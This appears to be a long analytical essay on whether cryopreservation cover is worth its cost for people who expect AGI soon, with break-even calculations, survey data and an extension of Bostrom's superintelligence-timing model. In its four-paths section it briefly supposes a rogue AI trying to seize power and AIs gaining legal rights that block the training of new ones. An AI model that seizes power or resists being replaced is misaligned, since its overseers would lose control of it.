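Impatience is a poor reason to prefer early revival, because a person in storage doesn't experience the wait. Discounting the future at 2% a year would make a life that resumes in 20 years worth about 35 times as much to that person as the same life resuming in 200. The risk that something goes wrong in the meantime is a good reason to prefer an early date, but the chance of revival already includes that risk, so discounting for it would count it twice.

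Someone who hopes to see the distant future would not lose by waking early. Medicine that can revive the dead can probably also stop ageing, so a person who wakes in 2047 has a good chance of living to see 2227.

Knowing people after revival matters more. Someone who wakes after 20 years may find their spouse and friends alive and their children middle-aged. They could still speak the language as people use it, and might recover some of their property or return to their profession. After 200 years they would probably have none of this. For the 30-year-old in the earlier example, the break-even value falls from $15 million to $12 million if the company of people she loves makes a revived life worth a quarter more. This effect is much smaller than that of the 3.5-fold improvement in the chance that storage lasts.

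Whether a customer's family is alive to see him revived also depends more on when medicine ends ageing than on when revival happens. If ageing stopped killing people in 2040 but revival took until 2100, a daughter born in 2000 would probably still be alive to meet her father, though she would be 100 and might have lived more years than he had.

Waking early has a drawback if the first revivals are crude. According to Harms, Nectome asks its clients whether they want to be revived among the first or wait until the technique is well established, and whether they would accept emulation. Waiting ten more years at a 1% yearly risk reduces the chance of revival by about a tenth, which may be worth accepting for a safer procedure.

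Some people say they would rather stay dead than wake among strangers. Unless their families sign up too, a revival in 2200 is worth nothing to them, and AGI soon may be the only thing that makes signing up worth considering, because it could allow revival while people they know are still alive. Signing up a couple and their two children would cost $320,000 at Alcor's price for preserving only the head.

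## Does a short horizon make other uses of the money better?

A year's cover can be worth its price and still be a poor purchase if the same money would do more elsewhere. The break-even values so far assume that a dollar not spent on cover buys a dollar's worth of something else. That may be wrong for someone who expects AGI soon, because AGI could change what savings or donations are worth.

In *I will not sign up for cryonics*, a LessWrong user turned down having Alcor preserve their head for about $30 a month, partly because it seemed unhealthy to spend that much of their income on a dream. One commenter asked what better use they had for the money.

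### Retirement savings and spending now

In the discussion under *Cryonics support is a cached thought?*, one participant argued that people who earn more than they need give up less by paying for cryonics if AGI timelines are short and the risk of catastrophe is high. Their retirement savings are worth much less if they may never retire in a normal world.

Suppose a 30-year-old thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone before she retires, and a 30% chance that AGI will make everyone so rich that her savings won't matter. A dollar in her retirement fund is then worth about 40 cents to her, so $675 spent on cover costs her only $270 worth of retirement. Her break-even value falls from $21.4 million, the figure at a 30% risk of catastrophe, to $8.6 million. Cover loses less of its value than savings do because a good AGI would make savings pointless, but a person who died before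 it arrived would still need reviving.

Another participant replied that this might hold for someone who had already retired. For everyone else, they argued, retirement saving and cryonics both look worse, so the money from both should go to a holiday, a sabbatical or something else with value in the present. Comparing cryonics with spending the money now is the right way to measure its cost. If a dollar spent on a holiday this year is still worth a full dollar, the break-even value goes back to $21.4 million, however little the retirement fund is worth.

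The first participant answered that they were "near maxed out" on buying short-term happiness. Their remaining ideas, such as finding a great personal assistant, seemed like a lot of effort, so they saw no reason to keep the money except to use it later.

Expecting a short horizon pushes people towards this position. A woman who spends $45,000 a year and saves $15,000 could stop saving and spend all $60,000. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to how much a person spends, which would make an extra dollar worth 75% as much to her as before. Her break-even value would be about $16 million, between the two earlier figures.

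Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks extra spending quickly loses its appeal. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he recommends doing the most important things on a bucket list early, but warns that living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a month or perhaps a year and then feels empty. Even the shortest AI timelines he has seen are long enough for this to happen. He also recalls that staff at the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them.

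People who expect AGI soon disagree about how much to save for retirement. *Rational retirement plans*, a LessWrong discussion, opens by suggesting that people plan only for the next 20 years, because after that money will buy almost nothing extra. Denkenberger (2025), in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, reports that many people advise those with short timelines to save nothing for retirement, while some advise saving more than usual. He thinks the right amount is somewhere in between, and proposes that people estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire and save that percentage of what they would otherwise save. At 40%, the woman who saves $15,000 a year would save $6,000. The $9,000 this frees is more than 13 times the price of a young person's cover. Denkenberger would give much of it to charity. He is less keen on spending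 it on bucket lists, because if AI goes well, the things on them will become easier and cheaper.

Savers can also change their minds and spend the money on something else, but they can't recover a term insurance premium after the year it covers. Americans can empty a retirement account early for a 10% penalty plus tax, and Mowshowitz points out that the tax advantages outweigh the penalty after relatively few years. A contributor to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* argues that a Roth account, which people fund from taxed income, beats an ordinary savings account even for someone certain the world will end by 2030, because they can still withdraw the money.

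Savings can therefore partly replace insurance. Someone with about $89,000 in a retirement account could withdraw it after a terminal diagnosis, pay the early-withdrawal penalty and still have the $80,000 Alcor requires, before income tax. But the money would not get her cryopreserved if she died in a car crash without having signed up.

A commenter on Denkenberger's post questioned whether people should sacrifice anything for their distant future selves. If a person is only a chain of psychological connections that weakens over time, then saving for retirement is like saving for someone else's retirement. This objection is stronger against retirement saving than against cryopreservation, at least for people who think the revived person would be them at all, because a person's mind doesn't change in storage. A woman who dies at 31 and wakes in 2080 with her memories intact would be psychologically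 closer to the woman who bought the cover than she would have been at 70.

### Planning for the worlds that survive

Some people respond to the whole objection by arguing that planning for a normal future makes sense even when the risk of catastrophe is very high. A LessWrong participant pointed out that ordinary plans help if the world survives, and that dropping them usually does nothing to help if it doesn't. For example, skipping cryonics or college would not make extinction any less bad.

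The user who put the chance of catastrophe at 90% was not convinced. They thought a rational person with that estimate would give short-term pleasure a higher priority and reconsider long projects that are unpleasant in the meantime.

The earlier example of a 75-year-old shows when each of them is right. If she values revival at $5 million and there is no risk of catastrophe, a year's cover is worth $5,250 to her and costs $4,025. At a 90% risk, the cover is worth only $525. If she would otherwise spend the $4,025 on a trip with her grandchildren this summer, she should take the trip, because she will enjoy it whether or not the world ends later. But if she would otherwise leave the money to her grandchildren to spend after AGI arrives, the bequest also loses 90% of its value. It is then worth about $400 to her, less than the $525 the cover is worth, so cover is still the better choice.

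Planning for the surviving worlds therefore makes sense when choosing between long-term plans, because the risk reduces the value of all of them by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same. It gives no reason to prefer a long-term plan to something that brings its benefits before the catastrophe. The date of AGI also matters. If AGI is 20 years away, a 75-year-old would spend most of what she saves before it arrives, and that money keeps its full value.

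### Staying alive until the cures

The money could also go toward making an ordinary death less likely. In the LessWrong thread about the $500 offer, one commenter complained that people discuss cryonics as though the only alternative were to do nothing. He thought a young person would gain orders of magnitude more from joining a gym.

In the worked examples, cover rescues 3% of the people who die while they have it. If reaching the cures alive is worth as much as being revived, anything that cuts a person's risk of death by more than 3% does more for them than cover does, at any age. For a 30-year-old who expects cures in ten years, cover adds about 0.05 percentage points to her chance of a very long life. Cutting her 1.6% risk of dying before then by a tenth would add 0.16 points.

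The more likely revival is, the more another use of the money must cut a person's risk of death to match cryopreservation. If a friendly superintelligence revived everyone it could, cryopreservation cover might reverse 15% of deaths, and few habits cut a person's risk by that much.

The gym may not be the best example for someone with a short horizon, because exercise mostly prevents diseases that come decades later. A 30-year-old would probably gain more before 40 from driving less or getting treatment for depression. For a 60-year-old, exercise and blood pressure pills can help within the decade.

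Early cures make all of this more valuable. A 30-year-old who avoids a fatal crash gains perhaps 50 years if ageing is still killing people in 2080, but she may gain centuries if medicine ends ageing in 2040. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded that people who expect AI to end ageing this century have a very strong selfish reason to increase their life expectancy. One commenter had changed their diet because of this idea, prioritising their brain because they expected future medicine to repair the rest of the body more easily.

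Looking after the brain also helps with cryopreservation, since dementia destroys some of what revival would need. Other healthy habits make cover cheaper and easier to get. Most habits cost little or no money, so they hardly compete with a $675 budget, though they do compete for effort. *Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI*, an essay by a writer whom Nectome hired, suggests one way cover could do harm. The writer had felt pressure to adopt "burdensome diets" in order to live longer, and making plans for preservation and retirement eased it. On the figures above, a member who relaxes enough to raise their risk of death by more than 3% loses more than the cover gives them.

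### Giving the money away

For people who expect AGI to be dangerous, the obvious alternative to cryopreservation is funding work to make AGI safer. The writer hired by Nectome, who takes the danger very seriously, accepts that anyone who could significantly reduce the risk for the price of a cryopreservation should do that instead, but adds that most people can't buy a serious change in the world's future at any price.

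Whether a donation is better than cover depends on whose survival the buyer cares about. A 30-year-old pays $150,000 in cover for each percentage point of her own chance of revival. If she cares only about her own life, a donation would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe at the same price to match that. $1.5 million would have to cut the risk by ten points, which is hard to believe. If she cares about everyone equally, the donation is better as long as each percentage point costs less than $1,200 trillion, about ten years of the world's economic output, because it helps about eight billion people at once.

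On an impartial view, other charities also do much better than cover. A LessWrong contest essay used an old estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation prevented one death for every $2,500. At that rate, preserving a head for $80,000 would need a 10% chance of adding 8,000 years to somebody's life to do as much good as donating the money. If the 30-year-old donated her $675, it would have a 27% chance of saving a child, about 6,000 times her own chance of being revived. niplav's estimate that a revived life would last 4,260 years narrows this gap but does not close it. If AGI ended ageing, a child saved today could live that long too.

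Forum contributors argued mostly about which budget should pay for cryonics. The essay grouped it with housing, ice cream and travel, as something people may buy for themselves after deciding how much to give away. Another contributor made the same point about a gym membership, which may keep a donor healthy enough to do more good but doesn't count as a donation.

One participant said they had never met anyone who defended cryonics as altruism and then paid for a stranger's membership instead of their own. They took this as a sign that the altruistic argument was a rationalisation. Others countered that supporters had paid for the preservation of Kim Suozzi, and that somebody had once given away an Alcor membership by lottery, though the winner never finished signing up.

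A few contributors thought cryopreservation cover could still count as altruism for an unusually productive person who works better without the fear of death. If that person does a great deal of good, even a very small gain in their output could be worth more than the cover costs. Another contributor found this argument faintly comic but conceded that it could be true of a very small number of people.

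Most of these arguments would be the same if AGI were a century away. But a short timeline changes which donations make sense, since money for AI safety has to arrive before AGI does. A commenter on Denkenberger's post noted that campaigns asking companies to improve animal welfare by some distant date become less attractive. Donations that do good quickly don't have this problem. Randall wrote in a separate post that a child saved in 2016 has had ten years of life that no later extinction can undo.

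### Calm, patience and false hope

Supporters also claim that being signed up improves life now, which would offset part of the cost even if revival never happens. The writer hired by Nectome describes "inner peace" after planning for cryopreservation and retirement, and less distress when family members fall ill. The writer also believes that the prospect of a very long life makes people more patient and less reckless. Somebody reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that some members feel able to think more clearly about the future because they no longer need to persuade themselves that the singularity will come in their lifetimes. If so, signing up might make a person's AGI timeline more accurate.

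Even modest peace of mind could change the decision for a young person. If revival is worth $5 million to her, the 30-year-old pays $675 a year for cover worth $225, so peace of mind worth $450 a year would make up the difference.

All of this comes from personal reports, including one from someone the provider paid. People who expected to feel calmer are also the most likely to have signed up. Mowshowitz argues that being unprepared for a normal future is stressful, so saving for retirement may bring the same calm. Signing up might make other people feel worse. *Hope and False Hope*, a LessWrong essay, suggests that hope takes energy and attention, so people may avoid hopes they expect to fail. Someone who already worries about AI every morning may not want another uncertain outcome to think about.

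### What people with short timelines do

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of cryopreservation sign-up rates between people with short and long AGI timelines, but there are anecdotes about pensions. In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, tobyj recalls meeting an AI alignment researcher at a London party in 2022 who said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension, because they all doubted they would need it. Two commenters replied that they still paid into theirs, while a third regretted every contribution.

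*LessWrong and cryonics* reports that 13% of experienced LessWrong members surveyed in 2013 had signed up for cryonics and no newcomers had, even though the experienced members gave it a lower chance of working (15% on average, against 21%). The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* reports that 47 of 2,565 respondents were cryonics members or were finishing the paperwork. In the 2023 survey, the figure was 24 of the 526 who answered the question, or 4.6%. The median respondent that year expected AI to do the intellectual work of human experts by 2030.

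So in 2023, when people already expected AGI soon, the proportion of members was higher, which is the opposite of what Randall expected. But the 2023 survey had only 558 respondents, and a small survey may attract a community's most committed people. It also predates Randall's 2025 question.

Alcor's membership has not fallen either. It was 1,062 in the mid-2010s. Alcor's *Membership Statistics* for 2021 show growth from 1,338 in January to 1,396 in November, or about 5% a year. Membership later passed 1,500, which Alcor credited to rising awareness and its links with well-known futurists, according to the Cryonics Society's *FutureNews*. By March 2026 it was about 1,600, an average growth rate of around 3% a year since November 2021. Many things could explain the slower growth, and the totals don't show what members believe about AI or how many left.

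Even a good comparison might be weak evidence of whether people think cover is worth buying, because many who want it never sign up. In the 2023 survey, 113 people said they would like to sign up but hadn't got around to it, nearly five times the number of members. *Cryonics p(success) estimates…* reports that their median estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, if no global catastrophe happened first, was 30%, compared with 17.5% among members. In another survey, of people recruited mostly from online cryonics communities, the Cryonics Society found that only about 55% had fully signed up, and suspected that clumsy paperwork was partly to blame. With delays like these, a change in people's AGI timelines may not show up in membership figures for years.

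## How should someone decide when the date of AGI is uncertain?

Few people who expect AGI soon are sure of the year, and this uncertainty makes cryopreservation cover worth more than it would seem if they planned around a single date. Suppose a 30-year-old thinks there is an 80% chance that cures for ageing and disease will reach her in ten years, and a 20% chance that they will take fifty. If she assumes the ten-year date, she will estimate a 1.6% chance of dying first. If she assumes the average date, eighteen years away, she will estimate about 3.6%. Her actual risk is the average of 1.6% and 40%, the risks over ten and fifty years, weighted by the probability of each date. That is about 9%, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the fifty-year case.

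Most deaths come late in life, so someone who considers only the average forecast date for AGI overlooks the futures in which they would most need preservation. Waiting forty more years can make a person 25 times as likely to die before AGI arrives, so a late arrival matters far more to the decision than its probability suggests.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts changed sharply in the autumn of 2026 and still differ by more than a decade. Early in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in about three months, and in November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

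Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel interviewed two forecasters who disagree. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a 10–20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that AI can greatly speed up its own development without much more computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 above 50%.

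Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard way of training AI from human feedback, expects progress to become much faster within a year or two. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as fast and easily as they can, though he hopes they will do better.

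Other people expect AI research to hit diminishing returns. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises their argument that each advance takes more resources than the last, so even automated research could run short of computing power and money.

Recent experience favours the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

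Forecasters have sometimes been more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But forecasts for a test of hacking skill were 20 points too low.

Todd also shared the common view that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, and that forecast was correct. Hanania likewise argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but that the transformation they expected to follow has been slow to appear. The arrival of cures is a transformation of this kind, and its date matters most to someone considering cryopreservation.

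### The record of life-extension forecasts

Forecasters of longer lives have done much worse than forecasters of AI, and they have erred by expecting progress too early rather than too late. More collects examples. In 1964 a group of scientists expected chemical control of ageing by the early twenty-first century. Two polls in 1969 gave dates between 1993 and 2017. Bernard Strehler, a leading researcher on ageing, later expected a breakthrough between 1981 and 2001. In 1978 the writer Robert Anton Wilson described something close to longevity escape velocity, arguing that if lifespans doubled in his generation, people would live to see later discoveries triple them.

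The inventor Ray Kurzweil, an Alcor member, wrote in 1999 that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019. In the United States it was 78.7 years in 2018, the same as in 2010. In 2017 Kurzweil predicted that the public would reach longevity escape velocity in another 10 to 12 years, a period that has not yet ended. Max More thinks most of Kurzweil's forecasts have held up well but doubts this one. Kurzweil calls cryonics his "Plan D", because plans A to C are "don't die".

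More used to head Alcor, so he had a reason to collect failures of cryonics' main rival. One of his examples also counts against cryonics. In a 1975 poll, most experts in the field expected safe, perfected freezing by 2000.

These failures are weaker evidence against today's forecasts than their number suggests. The forecasters shared the same hopes and drew on similar laboratory results, so their mistakes were not independent. They also had no new source of research effort, while Amodei and Hassabis expect AI to provide one.

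Researchers have lacked an agreed explanation of ageing. At Alcor's 2012 conference, one speaker blamed accumulated damage, another genetics and a third a built-in programme. AI might settle that argument quickly, but it would still have to wait for trials to show whether a treatment lengthens life.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that radiology would no longer be a profession within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him explaining that cheaper readings led to more scans and that he "didn't know enough about radiologists and what they do". He was right about the technology, and counts around a hundred approved AI systems that interpret scans. His mistake shows that an AI's ability doesn't reliably predict what happens in hospitals.

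It therefore makes sense to forecast AGI and the delay between AGI and cures separately. Todd found that company leaders' AI forecasts slipped. If forecasts of cures slipped as much, "ten years" would mean ten to thirty. Someone could accept a forecast of AGI in 2028 and still expect cures around 2052. A 30-year-old would then have about a 6% chance of dying before cures arrive, compared with 1.6% if they came in 2037. For a 75-year-old, the chance would be about 97%, compared with 37.5%.

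### Four paths instead of one date

The writer Nectome hired asks whether cryopreservation makes sense on each of four paths, rather than choosing a date. The writer finds some merit in the company's service on all four.

In the utopian scenario, AI soon cures disease and ageing. The writer concedes that some young people would then be fine without preservation, and bases the case for preservation on older and sicker people. The writer's 90-year-old grandmother might live to see the cures, but her husband did not.

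The writer accepts that preservation matters little if AGI leads to extinction, but argues that caring for people you love keeps its value even if the world is about to end. This may be true, but it is an equally good reason to take a holiday with them.

The case for cryopreservation is easiest to make if AI slows down. Progress might hit a technical wall, a financial crash might end the boom, or governments might agree on limits, as they did with nuclear testing. People would then age and die much as they do now, and cover would protect them for a normal lifetime.

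The last path is a muddle, which the writer thinks is most likely. A rogue AI might try to seize power too early and fail, and governments might respond by banning civilian AI. Or AIs might win legal rights that stop companies from training new ones, leaving the world with AI that is superhuman in some ways but can't replace people. The writer believes the arguments for cryopreservation almost always hold despite such surprises. But a muddle could also endanger storage. The writer replies that chemically fixed brains can survive disruption, which is a selling point for Nectome.

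The essay gives no probabilities or prices, so it can't show whether cover is worth buying, but it does show why a single forecast is a poor basis for the decision. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz makes a similar point about AI policy, arguing that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case things take longer.

### Three people and three dates

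A full calculation needs a probability for each date. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in 2028, a 30% chance in 2043 and a 20% chance in 2068. The first date is close to Patel's forecast and the second to Erdil's, while the third allows for a plateau or a long halt. The assumed risk of catastrophe is higher if AGI comes sooner, and averages 28%. As before, cures reach patients nine years after AGI and revival becomes possible after twenty.

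| | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2043 | AGI in 2068 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Cures reach patients | 2037 | 2052 | 2077 |
| Revival becomes possible | 2048 | 2063 | 2088 |
| Chance of dying before the cures, age 30 | 1.6% | 6% | 40% |
| Chance of dying before the cures, age 75 | 37.5% | 97% | 100% |
| Chance of dying before the cures, terminally ill | 100% | 100% | 100% |

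The other assumptions follow the earlier examples. Sixty percent of deaths lead to adequate preservation, and storage has a 1% chance of failing each year. If storage lasts and no catastrophe happens, a well-preserved person has a 7% chance of revival. After allowing for storage, that gives about 5%, the figure used before, for someone who dies now. The two healthy people pay Alcor's dues and $1,000 in premiums per percentage point of risk until they die, the cures arrive or a catastrophe happens. The terminally ill person can't get insurance and pays $80,000 in cash. Joining takes each person $2,000 worth of time.

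The next table gives each person's break-even value of revival, first as if they were certain of the date and then with all three dates weighted by probability.

| | Healthy, age 30 | Healthy, age 75 | Terminally ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of 2028 | $17 million | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Certain of 2043 | $11 million | $4.2 million | $3.5 million |
| Certain of 2068 | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | $4.0 million |
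| All three dates | $6.6 million | $4.3 million | $3.8 million |
| Expected cost, all three dates | $20,200 | $71,200 | $82,000 |
| Chance of revival, all three dates | 1 in 330 | 1 in 61 | 1 in 47 |

The date matters a lot to the 30-year-old and very little to the other two. If she plans around 2028, the likeliest date, she needs to value revival at $17 million or more for cryopreservation to be worthwhile. If she includes all three dates, $6.6 million is enough, because 78% of her chance of revival comes from the 2068 case, even though she gives it only a 20% probability.

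For the 75-year-old, cryopreservation is slightly better value if AGI comes early than if it comes late. She needs less storage, and if AGI in 2028 ends in catastrophe, she has paid for only about a year of cover. For the dying person, the shorter wait for an early AGI roughly offsets its higher risk.

If revival is worth $5 million to them, the dying person and the 75-year-old should buy cryopreservation, but the 30-year-old should not, at least not yet.

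### Signing up, insuring only, or waiting

A healthy person can postpone buying insurance until she knows more about AGI, instead of buying it now and cancelling when the cures arrive. In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter recommended buying a 20-year term policy and reconsidering halfway through, when the buyer will know more about cryonics and their own finances. The commenter had plenty of term insurance but had not joined a cryonics provider.

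The danger in waiting is that illness can make a person uninsurable. The commenter thought this risk small compared with the risk of dying in a way that makes preservation impossible. Someone replied that a large risk is no reason to ignore a small one. The reply is right that a percentage point of survival is worth the same wherever it comes from. But removing a 5% risk of becoming uninsurable would raise the already small chance of revival by at most about a twentieth, not by five percentage points.

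More gives examples, some real and some hypothetical, of people who put off joining. One develops an autoimmune disease and can't get insurance. Another, aged 74, can no longer afford the premiums. A third dies of a heart attack and is cremated.

The 30-year-old has three main options:

- She can join now and keep her cover until the cures arrive.
- She can buy a convertible term policy in her own name without joining. If she learns that she is dying, she joins then and makes the provider the beneficiary. If AGI hasn't arrived by the time she is 50, she converts the policy and joins.
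- She can do nothing until she is 50, and join then if AGI hasn't arrived.

Suppose that insurance alone gives her half a member's chance of adequate preservation before 50, because nobody would be ready to respond to a sudden death. Suppose also that she can still get insurance at 50 and joins then. Her dues will be $750 a year instead of $450.

| | Chance of revival | Expected cost | Net value if revival is worth $5 million | Net value at $10 million | Net value at $110 million |
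|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join now | 1 in 330 | $20,200 | −$5,000 | +$10,300 | +$315,000 |
| Term insurance only | 1 in 380 | $13,800 | −$700 | +$12,400 | +$274,000 |
| Wait until 50 | 1 in 460 | $10,800 | About zero | +$11,100 | +$230,000 |

Waiting until 50 keeps almost three-quarters of her chance of revival for about half the cost. By then she will know which date for AGI was right, 2028 or 2043, and she pays for membership only if AGI hasn't arrived. Insurance without membership is the best choice if revival is worth between about $7 million and $15 million to her. With this choice, her family also receives the $80,000 if she dies too suddenly to be preserved, a benefit the table leaves out. If revival is worth more than $15 million to her, she should join now.

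These results assume that she joins at 50 if she waits. At $10 million, waiting is better than joining now by only about $800, so a 7% chance that she fails to join is enough to make joining now better. If 5% of those who mean to join lose interest each year, as in niplav's model, only 36% would still join after twenty years. Illness lowers the value of waiting by more than its probability suggests, because the people it makes uninsurable are the most likely to need preservation soon.

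A convertible policy protects her against illness but not against losing interest in cryopreservation. At $10 million, it is better than joining now only if she is at least 81% likely to join at 50. Someone who has meant to sign up for years but never done the paperwork should probably assume a lower probability and join now if they want cover.

The 75-year-old has much less to gain from waiting. If revival is worth $5 million to her, the next two years of cover cost slightly more than they are worth, and by 2029 she would know how an AGI in 2028 had turned out. Waiting until then would gain her about $2,200. But cover after that is worth about $13,000 to her, and she would lose all of it if she became uninsurable while waiting. Waiting is therefore a mistake if her chance of becoming uninsurable is above about 17%, which is plausible at her age. If revival is worth $10 million to her, even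 the next two years of cover are worth buying, and she should join at once.

### What would change each answer

For the 30-year-old, the decision depends most on how much she values revival. If she values it at $5 million, joining now is barely worth the cost when AGI is certain to come in 2068, and not worth it otherwise. If she values it at $10 million, joining is worthwhile as long as she gives 2068 at least a 3% chance and divides the rest between the earlier dates as before. She could therefore be 97% sure that AGI will come by 2043 and still have reason to join.

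Her other inputs matter less. If the risk of catastrophe were the same for all three dates, joining now would be worthwhile at $10 million until that risk reached about 50%. That is close to Christiano's estimate for a world that builds AI as fast as it can.

People disagree about the value of revival by far more than a factor of two. Zerner (2021), in *How much should we value life?*, advises concentrating on the inputs that can change an answer by orders of magnitude. He assumed that someone who reaches a good post-AGI world would live 100,000 years and that each year would be worth $500,000, for a total of $50 billion. At that value, a one-in-a-million chance of revival is worth $50,000, so the 30-year-old should join whatever she thinks about AGI. His pessimistic version, 10,000 years worth $1 million each, gives $10 billion and the same answer. With figures this large, the decision no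 longer depends on the evidence about preservation, storage or AI, which is a good reason to distrust the figures.

Zerner also relied on surveys of AI experts that suggested superintelligence around 2060. Five years later, Patel's date is 2030. Someone who bought a lifetime membership because of the 2060 forecast would now have reason to regret it, while someone who paid by the year could reconsider. Paying by the year would also let someone reconsider if today's forecasts turn out to be too early.

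The 75-year-old's decision depends mainly on the risk of catastrophe. At $5 million, cover stops being worthwhile if the risk is above about 34% for every date. Changing the dates alone doesn't reverse her answer, although it becomes a toss-up if she is certain AGI will arrive in 2068. Her health also matters, because the calculation uses average death rates and someone healthier would pay dues for more years before needing the service.

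At a value of $5 million, the terminally ill person should buy cryopreservation unless the risk of catastrophe is above about 46% or the chance of adequate preservation is below about 46%. She has more control over the chance of adequate preservation than the others do, because she can move near the provider and plan for a standby team. The price also matters more to her than the date of AGI. Sparks charges $45,000 for brain-only preservation, and if its method works as well for her, that price lowers her break-even value from $3.8 million to $2.2 million. If she bought life insurance before she fell ill, she may be able to pay by naming the provider as its beneficiary, but her family would not receive that money.

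## Does preservation become more valuable to society as AGI nears?

Governments and companies can speed AI up or slow it down, so the date AGI arrives is partly a choice. One of the strongest arguments for speed is that people are now dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Cryopreservation weakens this argument, because a delay does less harm if the people who die during it have some chance of being revived. On this view, preservation matters to everyone, not only to the people who buy it, and it matters most when AGI is close and governments and companies must decide how fast to proceed.

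### Bostrom's bet

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning about human extinction, makes the most detailed argument for building superintelligence quickly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone alive now will be dead within a century if nothing changes.

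His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

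(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 97%. The result depends on the size of the prize. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom counts only people alive now, not the generations that extinction would prevent. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as aliens, simulated worlds and the moral status of digital minds. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. When a reader objected to the 97% figure, he replied that it would be misleading to call such a risk "acceptable", since the model shows only that life expectancy would rise.

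### Another route to 1,400 years

In Bostrom's model, anyone who dies without superintelligence is never revived. If they instead have a chance s of being preserved and later revived, and a revived person also lives 1,400 years, then never launching superintelligence gives an expected 40 + s × 1,400 years of life. The highest risk at which launching still raises life expectancy falls to about 97% minus s.

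| Chance of revival without a launch (s) | Life expectancy without a launch | Highest risk at which launching raises it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 years | 97% |
| 5% | 110 years | 92% |
| 25% | 390 years | 72% |
| 40% | 600 years | 57% |

The last two values of s are close to the median answers that doctors and neuroscientists gave when asked about well-preserved brains. Even a 5% chance gives 70 expected years, more than the 40 that the average person has left. A failed launch takes all 40 of those years, but preservation takes none because it starts after death. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter found it ironic that Bostrom's reasoning makes a good case for cryonics if you replace the chance of doom with the chance that cryonics fails.

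Age hardly affects this. Someone with ten years left would gain from a launch at any risk below 99%, but a 25% chance of revival would lower that limit to 74%.

The table rests on several generous assumptions. Everyone who dies must have access to preservation, since s is an average over the whole population. Storage must last until revival, and people must value the revived life as fully their own. Above all, revival must be possible without the risky launch. If only a superintelligence can repair or emulate a brain, a world that never builds one will never revive anybody, and the limit returns to 97%.

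Ordinary neuroscience might eventually make revival possible, but the wait would be long. If it lasted until 2125, the neuroscientists' median date for human emulation, a 1% yearly risk of storage failure would cut a 25% chance of revival to 9%, and the limit would be 88% instead of 72%.

### What a delay costs

Few people want to give up superintelligence forever. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a ban of unlimited duration, seem to favour building it eventually. The more realistic choice is between launching early and launching later, when it might be safer. Preservation is more useful if superintelligence is delayed than if it is never built, because a later superintelligence could revive people who were preserved when they died waiting for it.

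Bostrom has a second model for this choice, in which safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Preservation needs only one extra term. If a is the share of today's people still alive at the launch, and s is now the chance that somebody who died earlier comes back after a successful launch, then

expected years = 40 × (1 − a) + [a + s × (1 − a)] × (1 − risk at launch) × 1,400.

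Setting s to zero gives Bostrom's formula. The next table shows the delay that maximizes people's expected years if the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Chance that a person who dies while waiting comes back | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% | Remaining risk at launch, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 5% | 1.1 years | 9.9 years | 18% |
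| 25% | 3.2 years | 12.4 years | 13% |
| 40% | 5.4 years | 15.1 years | 10% |

So preservation would justify a longer delay, but only by a few years, and only if nearly everybody had it.

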